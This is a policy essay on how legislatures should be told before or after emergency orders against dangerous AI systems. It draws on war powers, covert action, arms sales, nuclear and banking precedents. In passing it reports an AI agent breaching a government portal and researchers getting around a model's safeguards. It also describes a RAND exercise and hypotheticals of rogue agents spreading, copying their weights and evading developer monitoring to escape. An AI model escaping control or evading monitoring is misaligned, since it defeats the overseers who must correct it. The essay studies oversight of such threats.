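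Services Australia took the Medicare web portal offline on September 15, two days before it briefed the responsible minister's advisers. The minister's team told the Prime Minister's office on Saturday, September 19. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the September 24 press conference in New York where Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. Press accounts mention no earlier notice to parliament. If the law had required the agency to inform parliament before switching off the portal, and parliament had been told no sooner than the public, the vulnerable server would have stayed online for nine more days. OpenAI's agent had finished with the server in June, so the risk was that someone else would find the same way in.

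Politicians may have had some effect on the timing. On the Saturday, an aide to the minister asked whether Services Australia had told the government's AI Safety Institute. When the answer was no, the aide suggested doing so on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised." Officials who expect questions later have a reason to inform people now, and this doesn't slow the response. In another message in the papers, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented. Such a deal could have kept parliament uninformed for longer.

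Parliament was able to question OpenAI on October 6, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the committee on AI. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." Ministers could apply the same advice when deciding whether to brief a committee before they have all the facts.

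To speed up reporting by developers, the government's own review included among its 18 recommendations a requirement that AI companies report safety incidents within set times, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. A 24-hour limit that started when OpenAI recorded the breach would have saved four weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

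### The controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department acted much faster in June, and legislators had no visible part in its decision. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. Exactly when it learned of the report is not public, but Fable 5 had been out for only days when Commerce sent its letter on Friday, June 12. The department used its powers over exports (Dasgupta 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*).

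News accounts of the order mention no notice to Congress, before or after. The House members who wrote six days later to ask for the order's legal basis evidently hadn't received an explanation that satisfied them. Commerce let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. No public record shows that Commerce briefed Congress during the 18 days between the order and the lifting of the controls.

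Officials might have been able to brief a few members first without losing time. A senior administration official claimed that Anthropic's response to the government's concerns led to the controls, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). If so, the two sides had been talking before the letter went out, and someone could have called the committee chairs during those talks. This is weak evidence, because the official was unnamed and had an interest in blaming the company.

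Some congressional staff already knew the background. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in late April the two companies had each given a House committee's staff a classified briefing on their newest models and the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a briefing takes hours out of an ordinary working week, and staff who have had one need less explanation in an emergency.

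It is harder to judge whether a briefing would have improved the order. Anthropic had cut off every customer, not only foreign nationals, because it had no reliable way to check nationality. A legislator might have asked how the company was supposed to tell which users were foreign nationals. But only Anthropic knew the answer, and it could have raised the same problem in one phone call.

The two sides still disagree about how real the danger was. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the ways around its safeguards "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. If Anthropic is right, the order was close to a false alarm, and 18 days without the models is the kind of loss that $F$ stands for. If the government is right, even a few hours' delay might have helped attackers. Legislators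 would have had to choose between these accounts on a Friday afternoon, with little ability to test either.

### RAND's simulated crisis meetings

We don't yet know from real incidents how long senior officials would argue about a large AI attack. The closest substitute is a set of exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran at RAND and described in *Infinite Potential* (2025). They held the same simulated crisis meeting four times, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. About a third of the 50 or so players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis.

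Each exercise lasted two hours and had two rounds. In the first, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. The second round was set a week later, when the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

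The players' main difficulty was not knowing whom they were fighting. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI had done it, and they didn't think the government could do both. In all four exercises, some players therefore wanted the government to get faster at tracing attacks to their source. They also identified a few steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered. Officials could order these in the opening hours, before the experts knew who was responsible.

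Players in every exercise also doubted that the government could carry out a broad shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or how to get the companies running them to shut them off at short notice. They wanted a detailed plan before any crisis began. They worried much more about the verification and compliance steps described above than about the time needed to reach a decision.

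The exercises don't show how many hours a real decision would take. RAND didn't time the players' decisions, and the week between the rounds was part of the script. Players in a two-hour game also have no lawyers to consult and don't lose a night's sleep.

The exercises also provide no evidence about briefing legislators. All the roles were in the executive branch, and the findings don't mention Congress. An easy way to learn more would be to add a committee chair whom the players must brief before they act, and to time how long the response takes.

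One group pointed out that a rogue AI on this scale would probably have got into the telephone and data networks, so officials would need some other secure way to communicate. A minister calling to brief a committee chair that night couldn't be sure who was listening, or even who had answered.

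## Emergency exceptions and who judges them

A law that requires officials to tell legislators before acting usually has an exception for emergencies that leave no time to do so. In the hypothetical case, such an exception could let the minister sign the order at 1:15 a.m. instead of waiting for the committee chair's plane to land.

An emergency exception has three parts: wording that describes when officials may skip a duty, someone who decides whether the situation fits that wording, and something officials must give legislators afterwards, such as a written explanation. The official who wants to act usually makes the decision. The Congressional Review Act's exception for imminent threats has all three parts.

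American presidents have used emergency exceptions in war, covert action and arms sales for about fifty years, so there is a record of how well they work.

### "In every possible instance"

The U.S. Congress passed the *War Powers Resolution* (1973) over President Nixon's veto to get a say in decisions that might lead to another Vietnam. Section 3 requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending troops into hostilities, or into situations where fighting is clearly imminent. The word "possible" allows exceptions, but the Resolution doesn't define when consultation is impossible or assign anyone to judge it, so in practice the President decides.

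The President's duties after sending troops are much more precise. Within 48 hours he must send the leaders of both houses a written report on why he sent the troops, his legal authority, and how long he expects the operation to last. If the troops are in hostilities, he must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them to stay. He can take up to 30 more days if he needs the time to withdraw them safely.

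In 1973, a House committee said that consultation required the President to ask members for advice while the decision was still open, and that merely informing them was not enough. By that standard there has been "very little consultation," according to *War Powers Resolution*, Grimmett's (2012) review for the Congressional Research Service. Presidents have met congressional leaders before an operation began but after deciding to send troops, so those meetings were only briefings.

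Presidents have been much better at reporting afterwards. They submitted 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. Only one cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock. That report concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodia seized in 1975, and Congress received it after the operation to retake the ship had ended.

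Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, used a narrower count that excluded periodic updates and found 105 of the 48-hour reports through 2019. She classified 38 of them as involving actual or imminent hostilities. In 17 of those 38, the action lasted only a day or two, so it was over by the time the report to Congress was due.

Presidents have thus mostly met the 48-hour deadline but have mostly avoided the duty to consult. The deadline is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report was on time, while only the President knows whether a meeting was possible. It is also easier for him to accept. Every president since 1973 has regarded the Resolution as an intrusion on his powers, but a president gives up little by reporting an action he has already taken.

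### The 1980 hostage rescue

On April 24, 1980, American forces tried and failed to rescue the hostages held in Iran. President Carter reported the attempt to Congress but hadn't consulted it. His administration argued that a rescue was not an act of force against Iran, and that the mission depended on total surprise.

The Carter administration had time to consult Congress before the 1980 mission to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Officials had been meeting with members of Congress since the crisis began the previous year, and shortly before the mission the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to ask for formal consultations. Carter even outlined a rescue plan to the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, without telling him that it was under way.

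Carter's case for silence therefore rested on the need for secrecy rather than urgency, and the two need different limits. Urgency ends when the order goes out, but officials can claim a need for secrecy for months. AI emergencies could involve both. If an escaped agent could read a committee's email, it might learn from a written briefing that an order was coming and move its copies before the hosting company received it.

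Frank Church, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that Congress had to take part in deciding whether consultation was required. That seems unworkable when time is short, because asking Congress whether there is time to consult it is already a consultation. The official who wants to act will nearly always have to make the first judgment, and others can only check it later.

Courts have been reluctant to do the checking. In 1981 members of Congress sued President Reagan for sending military advisers to El Salvador without reporting them under the Resolution. A federal judge dismissed the case because she thought Congress, not a court, should decide whether the advisers faced hostilities. Vance himself later complained, in *Striking the Balance*, that the President had sent troops to Lebanon, Grenada and Central America without prior consultation.

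Congress and the President were still arguing about the War Powers Resolution in 2026. Just Security, a website on law and national security, describes it as requiring consultation and notification before American forces go in. Whatever congressional leaders were told before the war with Iran began on February 28, the argument soon moved on to when the war had to stop. According to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*, the administration claimed to have met the 60-day limit because a ceasefire on April 7 had ended the hostilities, although a naval blockade continued. On May 19, 80 days after the first strikes and 42 days after the ceasefire, the Senate voted to bring out of committee a resolution on removing American forces.

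### Ten months of silence

A covert action is an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The President must first sign a finding, a document that states why the action is necessary. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the intelligence committees of both houses must receive the finding before the action begins, but they cannot veto the action.

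If the President gives no prior notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited. The statute doesn't specify how many days are timely or list acceptable reasons for waiting.

On paper, the same statute requires a stronger reason for briefing only eight congressional leaders than for telling no one in Congress at first. To limit a briefing to those eight, the President must determine that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make this essential. He must then give the rest of both committees access within 180 days or explain why he still can't. A president who tells no one at first must eventually inform both committees in full.

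The requirement to notify Congress "in a timely fashion" was already law when President Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to free Americans held in Lebanon. Reagan signed a finding in January 1986 and kept it from Congress. The intelligence committees learned of the sales that November, after the press reported them. The Justice Department then concluded that the President could lawfully stay silent until he believed that telling Congress would no longer interfere with the operation's success, which would let the exception last as long as the operation did.

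Informal promises had not helped much. In 1984, after the mining of Nicaragua's harbors, the leaders of the Senate committee signed an agreement with the director of central intelligence on how he would report covert actions. They added to it in 1986, the same year the administration was hiding its arms sales to Iran, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

Congress rewrote the statute in 1991 but left "in a timely fashion" in place. The President had earlier objected to how congressional negotiators explained the phrase, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The new text did tighten the rules for written findings. If there is no time to write a finding, someone must record the President's decision when he makes it, and he has 48 hours to turn the record into a written finding. Apart from that 48-hour allowance, a finding can't approve something that has already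 happened.

An AI law could easily adopt this rule. In the hypothetical case, an aide would write down the minister's decision and reasons at 1:15 on Saturday morning, in perhaps three sentences, and the full explanation would be due by 1:15 on Monday morning. Writing the note would take a minute or two and would make it much harder to invent better reasons later.

### Emergency arms sales

The President must notify Congress 30 days before completing a large arms sale, or 15 days before a sale to close allies, including NATO members and Israel. He can waive this waiting period by stating that "an emergency exists" that requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security, but he must send Congress a detailed justification at the same time. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) lists the waivers since 2019.

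| Date of waiver | Buyers | What the sales included |
|---|---|---|
| May 24, 2019 | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan | 22 transfers, many for guided bombs |
| April 24, 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 8 and 29, 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery rounds |
| April 29 and May 10, 2024 | Ukraine | Support for missile systems, rocket launchers |
| February 28, 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits, bulldozers |
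| March 6, 2026 | Israel | Bombs |
| March 19, 2026 | The United Arab Emirates, Jordan, Kuwait | Missiles, radars, support equipment |

Nearly three years passed between the first and second waivers on the list. Over the next four years, secretaries of state from both parties used the waiver on eight dates. Some of these emergencies are easy to believe. Ukraine was fighting an invasion, and the March 2026 sales came within three weeks of the start of the war with Iran.

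The 2019 waiver looks more like a way around Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, Senator Robert Menendez had objected since 2018 to planned sales to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and the administration had followed custom by holding off on formally notifying Congress of them. The sales had already been delayed for months when the Secretary of State declared them too urgent for a 30-day wait.

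Congress objected to the sales but couldn't stop them. The Senate voted against all 22 transfers on June 20 (27 days after the waiver), and the House agreed on three of the resolutions on July 17 (54 days after). President Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override him. Without a waiver, the ordinary 30-day period would have ended before the House voted if it had taken as long. The waiver may therefore have limited Congress less than it seems. Congress has also never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of this kind.

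The wording of the waivers is also a worry, because the notices describe emergencies that require an "immediate sale" in almost identical terms, whether the product is artillery rounds or radars. The justifications behind them may be more specific, but wording that officials can copy from one notice to the next doesn't show that anyone thought hard about each emergency.

### Cyber operations and the 48-hour notice

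The rule for sensitive military cyber operations is probably the closest existing model for emergencies that unfold at computer speed. Because such an operation can be over in seconds, section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code requires no prior notice, so it needs no exception for urgency. The Secretary of Defense must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses in writing within 48 hours after the operation.

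The Secretary must give the committees the department's procedures for these notices and tell them about any change at least 14 days before it takes effect, so they can object to a bad procedure before an emergency. The committees also receive a quarterly briefing on military activities in cyberspace, which can cover operations too minor for a 48-hour notice.

Section 395 has weaknesses that an AI law shouldn't copy. Its 48-hour deadline for notice runs from the operation itself, so officials could argue that notice of a three-week operation isn't due until the operation ends. The War Powers Resolution avoids this problem by counting from when the troops go in. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 also leaves oversight unchanged for operations that prepare for a conventional attack.

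The section would probably not apply to the hypothetical case even if American forces deleted the copies themselves. It covers operations against a foreign country or a foreign terrorist organization, and an agent acting for nobody is neither. If the copies were on a server in another country, lawyers might argue that the operation affected that country. An order to an American hosting company would fall outside the section.

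The FRONTIER Act's three-day notice to Congress works much like section 395, so the bill needs an emergency exception only for its notice to the developer.

### If every AI threat is urgent

Suppose a legislature requires ministers to brief it before they respond to an AI threat, rather than notify it afterwards, but makes an exception for urgent threats. The obvious objection is that nearly every serious AI threat will be urgent. If an agent is copying itself, attacking a hospital or helping someone make a weapon, the minister can truthfully claim that there was no time for a briefing. In practice, legislators then never get to use their right to be briefed first, and voters may believe that parliament has a say when it doesn't.

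The objection is right about duties that take a long time to meet, but much weaker against short ones, because officials need the exception only when the harm would arrive before they could finish the briefing or the waiting period. Suppose there are eight threats, with 30 minutes, 2 hours, 7 hours, 1 day, 4 days, 2 weeks, 5 weeks and 10 weeks left before serious harm.

| Duty before acting | Threats that need the exception |
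|---|---|
| One-hour phone call | 1 of 8 |
| Committee meeting within 12 hours | 3 of 8 |
| 30-day waiting period | 6 of 8 |
| 60-day waiting period | 7 of 8 |

The eight threats are invented, and most real ones may well be fast-moving. A phone call takes an hour only if somebody answers. But the comparison suggests that a legislature can keep the exception from becoming routine by requiring less before officials act. A 60-day wait for emergency orders would be close to useless, since officials would waive it almost every time and soon get used to doing so.

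Defenders of exceptions reply that narrow triggers, written reasons and later review can keep them under control. The American record gives some support to each safeguard, but none works reliably alone.

A narrow trigger would replace "an emergency exists" with a more definite test, such as whether serious harm is likely before officials can reach a named legislator. Officials would still estimate the time until harm themselves, and they would have a reason to estimate low. Applying the test also takes time. The minister's lawyers might spend an hour debating whether the harm would be "serious" when they could have used that hour to find the deputy chair.

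Written reasons help only if they are specific. Under the War Powers Resolution, presidents must estimate how long an operation will last. Bridgeman found that in 19 of 21 reports on hostilities that didn't end within a day or two, the estimate was effectively that the operation would last until the mission was complete. A better form would require officials to state facts that someone could check: when they first learned of the danger, whom they tried to reach and at what time, and what they expected to happen before that person could be briefed.

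Later review requires a reviewer with the power to act. Congress can vote, but the President can veto the result. A lapse clause, such as the British seven-day rule, helps by putting the burden on the government, but a determined government can try to restart the time limit. During the Persian Gulf fighting of 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported six clashes as separate incidents, each with its own 60-day limit. The FRONTIER Act's limit on repeat provisional orders would make this tactic harder to use.

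An independent reviewer, such as Japan's commission, does not face election and could check every use of the exception within days. Its findings would carry more weight if it reported each case to the legislature separately.

### A false alarm

Suppose the engineer in the hypothetical case was wrong. The large files were a backup that a colleague had scheduled without telling anyone, and the two "copies" were part of it. The minister used the exception to skip the briefing and shut down a hosting company's machines for a weekend, and on Monday the committee chair wants to know why.

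The reviewer should ask whether the minister had good reason to believe at 1:15 a.m. that there was no time. It shouldn't matter that the belief turned out to be false. If every false alarm counted as an abuse, ministers would learn to wait, and eventually one would wait during a real escape. The note from 1:15 a.m. makes a fair judgment possible, because it shows what the experts had told the minister before anyone knew about the backup.

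A minister can also misuse the exception when the threat is real. If the agent had escaped but the deputy chair was at home with her phone on, the minister could have briefed her and still signed in time. Few people would complain after a successful shutdown, so a reviewer who looked only at failures would miss this case.

### A threat that grows for six weeks

Now suppose that on August 1 the oversight body's testers notice a model getting better at avoiding its developer's monitoring, and it improves slightly each week after that. Officials keep discussing it, but nobody tells the legislature because no single week looks like an emergency. On the night of September 12, the model is about to escape. The minister signs an order without a briefing and says, correctly, that there was no time for one.

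The officials had six weeks to brief the legislature and created the urgency by waiting, much as the 2019 arms sales had been pending for months before the administration declared an emergency. It makes more sense to let the order stand and make the officials explain the delay than to deny the exception to anyone who had time to brief earlier. Denying it would be fair to the legislature, but it would endanger everyone else by holding up the order when delay does the most harm.

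Starting the duty earlier would be better still. The covert-action statute requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" while an operation runs, whatever notice they gave at the start. An AI law could also require the oversight body to tell the committee when it first has credible evidence of a serious danger, even if nobody is proposing an order. The chair would then already know on September 12 which model was involved and what the tests had shown, and the minister's call might take five minutes.

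## How many people must be involved

A five-minute call from a minister to one committee chair is quick to arrange because only two people have to be available. If the minister also needs four colleagues to agree, or must reach eight legislators, someone is more likely to be asleep or unconvinced. Under American law, one official can take charge of a nuclear emergency, while protecting a failed bank's large depositors requires about ten people to agree.

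### One person in charge of nuclear emergencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has five commissioners who normally decide by majority vote. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the commissioners in Washington tried to decide together whether people living nearby should leave.

President Carter appointed the 12-member Kemeny Commission to assess, among other things, how the NRC had responded. The commission found that the agency had reacted "in an atmosphere of uncertainty" and that its actions were "ill-defined," according to Time's *Energy*. The commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator.

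In *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, Congress's auditors at GAO made a less drastic proposal. They criticised the commissioners for never clearly defining their own role and recommended a stronger chairman for daily operations, but thought a commission was better than a single head at deciding nuclear policy. This division seems sensible, since five people can spend a month arguing about a policy but not about how to respond to a damaged reactor.

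President Carter's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's commissioners but gave the chairman alone "all the functions vested in the Commission pertaining to an emergency" at a particular licensed facility. These include declaring the emergency, issuing orders and advising the public. Either house of Congress could have vetoed the plan, but the House rejected a resolution against it. The Supreme Court struck down this kind of one-house veto in 1983.

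The chairman must follow the commission's policy guidelines and tell the other commissioners what he has done "to the maximum extent possible under the emergency conditions." Once the emergency is over, he owes them "a complete and timely report." These duties amount to notice after action within the agency, with no deadline in hours. (They are the terms of 1980, and Congress has since legislated on the chairman's notices.)

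The other commissioners do most of their work before an emergency. According to the White House's *Message of the President*, the full commission would approve plans for various contingencies. All five could then debate ahead of time when to order an evacuation, and the chairman would apply their decision during the emergency.

The plan also addresses two risks of relying on one person. If the chairman might be unreachable, he can delegate his emergency powers to another commissioner or to staff. If he is ignoring a critical safety problem, any NRC employee may take it directly to the other commissioners.

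### A dispute over whether an emergency had begun

The chairman's powers caused a bitter argument in 2011, after a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Chairman Gregory Jaczko treated the disaster as an emergency for the United States. The drafters had meant the powers for accidents at American plants, but the NRC had also used them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes*. The other four commissioners didn't know what authority Jaczko was acting under, and no rule required him to declare which one he was using.

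In his message to Congress, Carter had promised that the plan would let the public hold "one individual" accountable. Three decades later, the House Oversight Committee (2011) warned that the NRC must not serve "just one individual's agenda." A rival report from Ed Markey's office (2011) claimed that Jaczko had kept his colleagues fully informed, and that they had tried to delay the task force studying what American plants could learn from Fukushima. Neither report was neutral, since the committee had a Republican majority and Jaczko had once worked for Markey.

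Jaczko defended himself in a letter on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission website, saying that most of the agency's work on Japan was communicating and monitoring. He could direct much of that without emergency powers.

The best evidence is the NRC inspector general's investigation. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the inspector general accepted that the crisis counted as an emergency and found that Jaczko had made "reasonable efforts" to keep the other commissioners informed. But the inspector general also found at least 15 occasions on which senior staff or commissioners thought Jaczko's conduct was intimidating or bullying.

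The episode provides little evidence about speed, because the damaged reactors were in Japan and no American official could give orders there. But it shows that colleagues can receive regular updates and still not know whether normal rules apply. An AI law could prevent this by requiring the minister to record when emergency powers begin and to send that one-line notice to everyone who would otherwise have had a vote.

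### Ten officials over a weekend

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with it, so customers with larger deposits can lose money. The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC protect them too if their losses would seriously harm the economy or the financial system.

GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) describes who must agree to use the exception. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the President. At full strength, the boards have five and seven members, so the recommendations need at least four and five votes. Including the Secretary, at least ten people must agree.

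Congress doesn't vote on the decision. The Secretary must notify the relevant committees within three days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), and GAO must review the decision.

California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. It was the 16th largest bank in the country, and around 80% of its deposits had been above the insurance limit at the end of 2021. Officials feared that customers of other banks would rush to withdraw their money. Two days later, on Sunday, March 12, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, and the Treasury Secretary invoked the exception for both banks.

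The FDIC and the Federal Reserve were quick partly because their staffs coordinated their analysis. When two boards consider the same evidence at the same time, the decision takes only as long as the slower board needs. It also helped that most banks were closed for the weekend and everyone knew they would reopen on Monday. Officials had invoked the exception five times in the 2008–2009 financial crisis, so they didn't have to invent a procedure.

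A single regulator had been far slower with the same bank, so ten people with a deadline can evidently act faster than one institution without one. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began working on an enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in August 2022 and hadn't finished when the bank failed seven months later, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*. The FDIC didn't substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed.

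It is harder to tell whether the extra votes improved the decision. The FDIC expects the rescue to cost $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from other banks. GAO found that withdrawals from smaller banks slowed the following week, though nobody can know what would have happened without the rescue. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers," and that the failures of two mid-sized banks posed little risk in isolation.

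The votes didn't stop officials from stretching the power. During the financial crisis they used the exception to justify two programs open to all banks, including healthy ones, so Congress narrowed the law in 2010. They also invoked it for Bank of America because they expected market pressure, but never finalised the guarantee. Requiring several bodies to agree protects against one reckless official, but it helps much less when officials at all of them fear the same thing.

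There is still a good reason to require more votes to rescue a bank than to shut down a reactor. Once depositors have withdrawn their guaranteed money, the government can't easily take it back, and other banks' customers may expect the same treatment next time. The NRC's chairman can lift a shutdown order when the danger has passed. Most emergency orders to suspend an AI system can also be lifted, but an order to delete one is hard to undo, as the guarantee is.

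### Reaching people at 1 a.m.

Adding people to a decision doesn't always make it slower. Suppose that each official has an 80% chance of answering within an hour at 1 a.m., whatever the others do. If the law requires at least $k$ of $n$ officials, the chance of reaching enough of them is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.8^{\,i}\, 0.2^{\,n-i}.$$

| Who must be reached | Chance within an hour |
|---|---|
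| One named chair | 80% |
| All five members of a council | 33% |
| Any four of the five | 74% |
| Any three of the five | 94% |
| The chair, or any of four people already authorised to stand in | Over 99.9% |
| Four of five on one board, five of seven on another, and a named secretary | 50% |

The 80% figure is invented, but the order of the rows would stay mostly the same with other plausible figures. A majority of a five-member council is easier to reach than one particular person. Rules are slow when they require everybody or combine several bodies. The bank-rescue rule has only an even chance of assembling enough people within an hour, which is dangerous if an AI agent is attacking a hospital, though tolerable when there is a whole weekend to act.

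Reaching three members doesn't mean they will agree. The officials' chances of being reached are also not independent, since all five might be at the same conference or on the same broken telephone network.

The two House bills require fewer people, and neither gives a veto to the officials who must be consulted. The FRONTIER Act requires only the Secretary of Commerce and the Under Secretary for AI security. If each official has the same 80% chance of being reachable within an hour, both are reachable 64% of the time. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, the two officials the Secretary must consult, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, through whom the Secretary acts. All four are reachable within an hour 41% of the time.

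In practice, departments have duty officers and deputies, so the real figures should be much better. But the US House of Representatives text doesn't say whether talking to a deputy counts as consulting the Secretary of Commerce. Adding a few words to settle this would save more time than removing one official from the list.

The bills also differ in how useful the consultation would be. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. An appointee can correct a technical misunderstanding but is poorly placed to resist a Secretary who wants to punish a company. The officials Homeland Security must consult run their own organisations and may know things that it doesn't, such as whether a foreign government is behind an attack.

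### What a technical council adds

Suppose one expert concludes that the agent in the hypothetical case has escaped, and the law requires two colleagues to check that conclusion before the minister can sign the order. Each colleague judges correctly 90% of the time, whether the alarm is false or real. The law could let the order go ahead if either colleague agrees, or only if both do.

| Rule | False alarms stopped | Real threats missed |
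|---|---|---|
| One colleague must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 99% | 19% |

The first rule stops a false alarm only when both colleagues recognise it ($0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$), and misses a real threat only when both are wrong ($0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$). The second rule stops more false alarms but lets almost one in five real threats continue. If missing a real threat is much worse than a needless shutdown, as it probably is with a self-copying agent, the first rule is better.

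The colleagues might need an hour to get to a secure computer, an hour to read the logs and an hour to talk. If they start at 1 a.m., the minister signs at 4 a.m. In the earlier model, where the copies double every six hours, this delay lowers the chance of catching every copy from about 88% to 83%. That loss seems worth accepting to stop four out of five false alarms.

If the shutdown is reversible, the minister can order it before the check is done, just as the order can come before a briefing. A false alarm would then cost the hosting company about three hours of business.

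All of this assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently. Three people who read the same misleading server log will probably make the same mistake, so it may be more useful for one of them to call the hosting company than for all three to study the log. Experts who are afraid of their chair aren't independent either. The inspector general's findings about Jaczko suggest that all five members of a council could end up deferring to the chair in an emergency.

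A council also guards against a minister who acts for the wrong reasons. A minister who dislikes a company, or wants to look decisive before an election, can more easily find one adviser to support a shutdown than three. The council doesn't need to vote beforehand to provide this protection. If it must record its view within a day of the order, a minister who expects it to disagree has a reason to hesitate.

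The NRC's arrangement suggests that the council's time would be better spent agreeing in advance on a list of evidence of self-copying that would justify a shutdown. An official on duty would then only have to check the evidence against the list. The European Union's scientific panel, which has 60 members and decides by majority vote, would be far better at writing such a list than at assessing a server log overnight.

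### Briefing only eight leaders

Lawmakers can be as hard to assemble as experts, so Congress lets the President limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members, known as the Gang of Eight. They are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior opposition member of each intelligence committee.

Congress created this option in 1980, after Carter had kept the Iran hostage rescue secret from its intelligence committees. The realistic alternative to briefing eight people was often briefing nobody. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in future "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know."

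Eight people are less likely to leak a secret than two full committees, and calling them takes less time. Supporters also point out that these eight have influence, since a leader who objects can go directly to the President and later press colleagues to withhold money.

Critics reply that the eight "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel," or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. This objection is strong because a senator who hears at 1 a.m. that an agent has copied its weights may not know whether two copies are a nuisance or a disaster. If she can't ask an aide who understands the subject, she can only decide whether she trusts the person briefing her.

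The senators who sponsored the rule expected the eight to decide when the full committees should hear more, under procedures the committees would write, but the committees' rules don't appear to contain any. In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to let the committees, rather than the President, control who attended limited briefings. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for smaller changes, such as requiring the President to give written reasons for limiting a briefing.

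Congress would also have less financial leverage over an AI order. The CIA pays for covert actions from a reserve that Congress refills each year, so unhappy congressional leaders can resist refilling it when it runs low. But ordering a company to switch off a model costs the government almost nothing.

Secrecy is also harder to justify in an AI emergency than in a covert operation. When Congress revised the rules for reporting covert action in 1991, its negotiators expected the executive branch to limit knowledge among its own staff as strictly as it did in Congress. By the time a minister signs an AI shutdown order, the developer's engineers, the oversight body and perhaps a hosting company already know about the danger, so excluding a committee's one AI specialist would do little to keep it secret.

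An American AI law could also limit notification to eight legislators, but let each bring one adviser to the call. The FRONTIER Act's notices go to four committees, whose chairs and senior opposition members would make a group of eight. If each answers within an hour 80% of the time, the chance of reaching all eight in that hour would be 17%. If the law required reaching only one of them from each party, the chance would be over 99%.

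### Britain's committee hears later

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, none of them ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then votes on its own members. They can see secret documents and are bound by the Official Secrets Act.

The committee differs from the Gang of Eight mainly in when it learns about operations. It generally examines them only after they have ended, unless the Prime Minister agrees to an earlier review or the intelligence agencies volunteer the information. It therefore adds no delay, but it also has no chance to object in time. However, its members can question officials together, discuss the evidence with each other and use their own staff. They can publish their findings, although the Prime Minister may remove material that would harm the agencies'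 work.

Nine people with a staff and months to work would probably catch more mistakes than eight people on a phone call. But the committee mainly oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, while the AI Security Institute belongs to the technology department. If a minister shut down a model on the institute's advice, questions about the decision might go to an ordinary parliamentary committee without regular access to secrets.

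### Recess, clearances and technical knowledge

A recess delays votes much more than it delays briefings. The Speaker of the House designated September 29 to October 6, 2025 as a "district work period" (Congressional Record, 2025), so members could expect to spend those eight days away from Washington. Any vote required by law during that period would have had to wait until members returned or were called back, but a required briefing could have taken place by phone with almost no delay.

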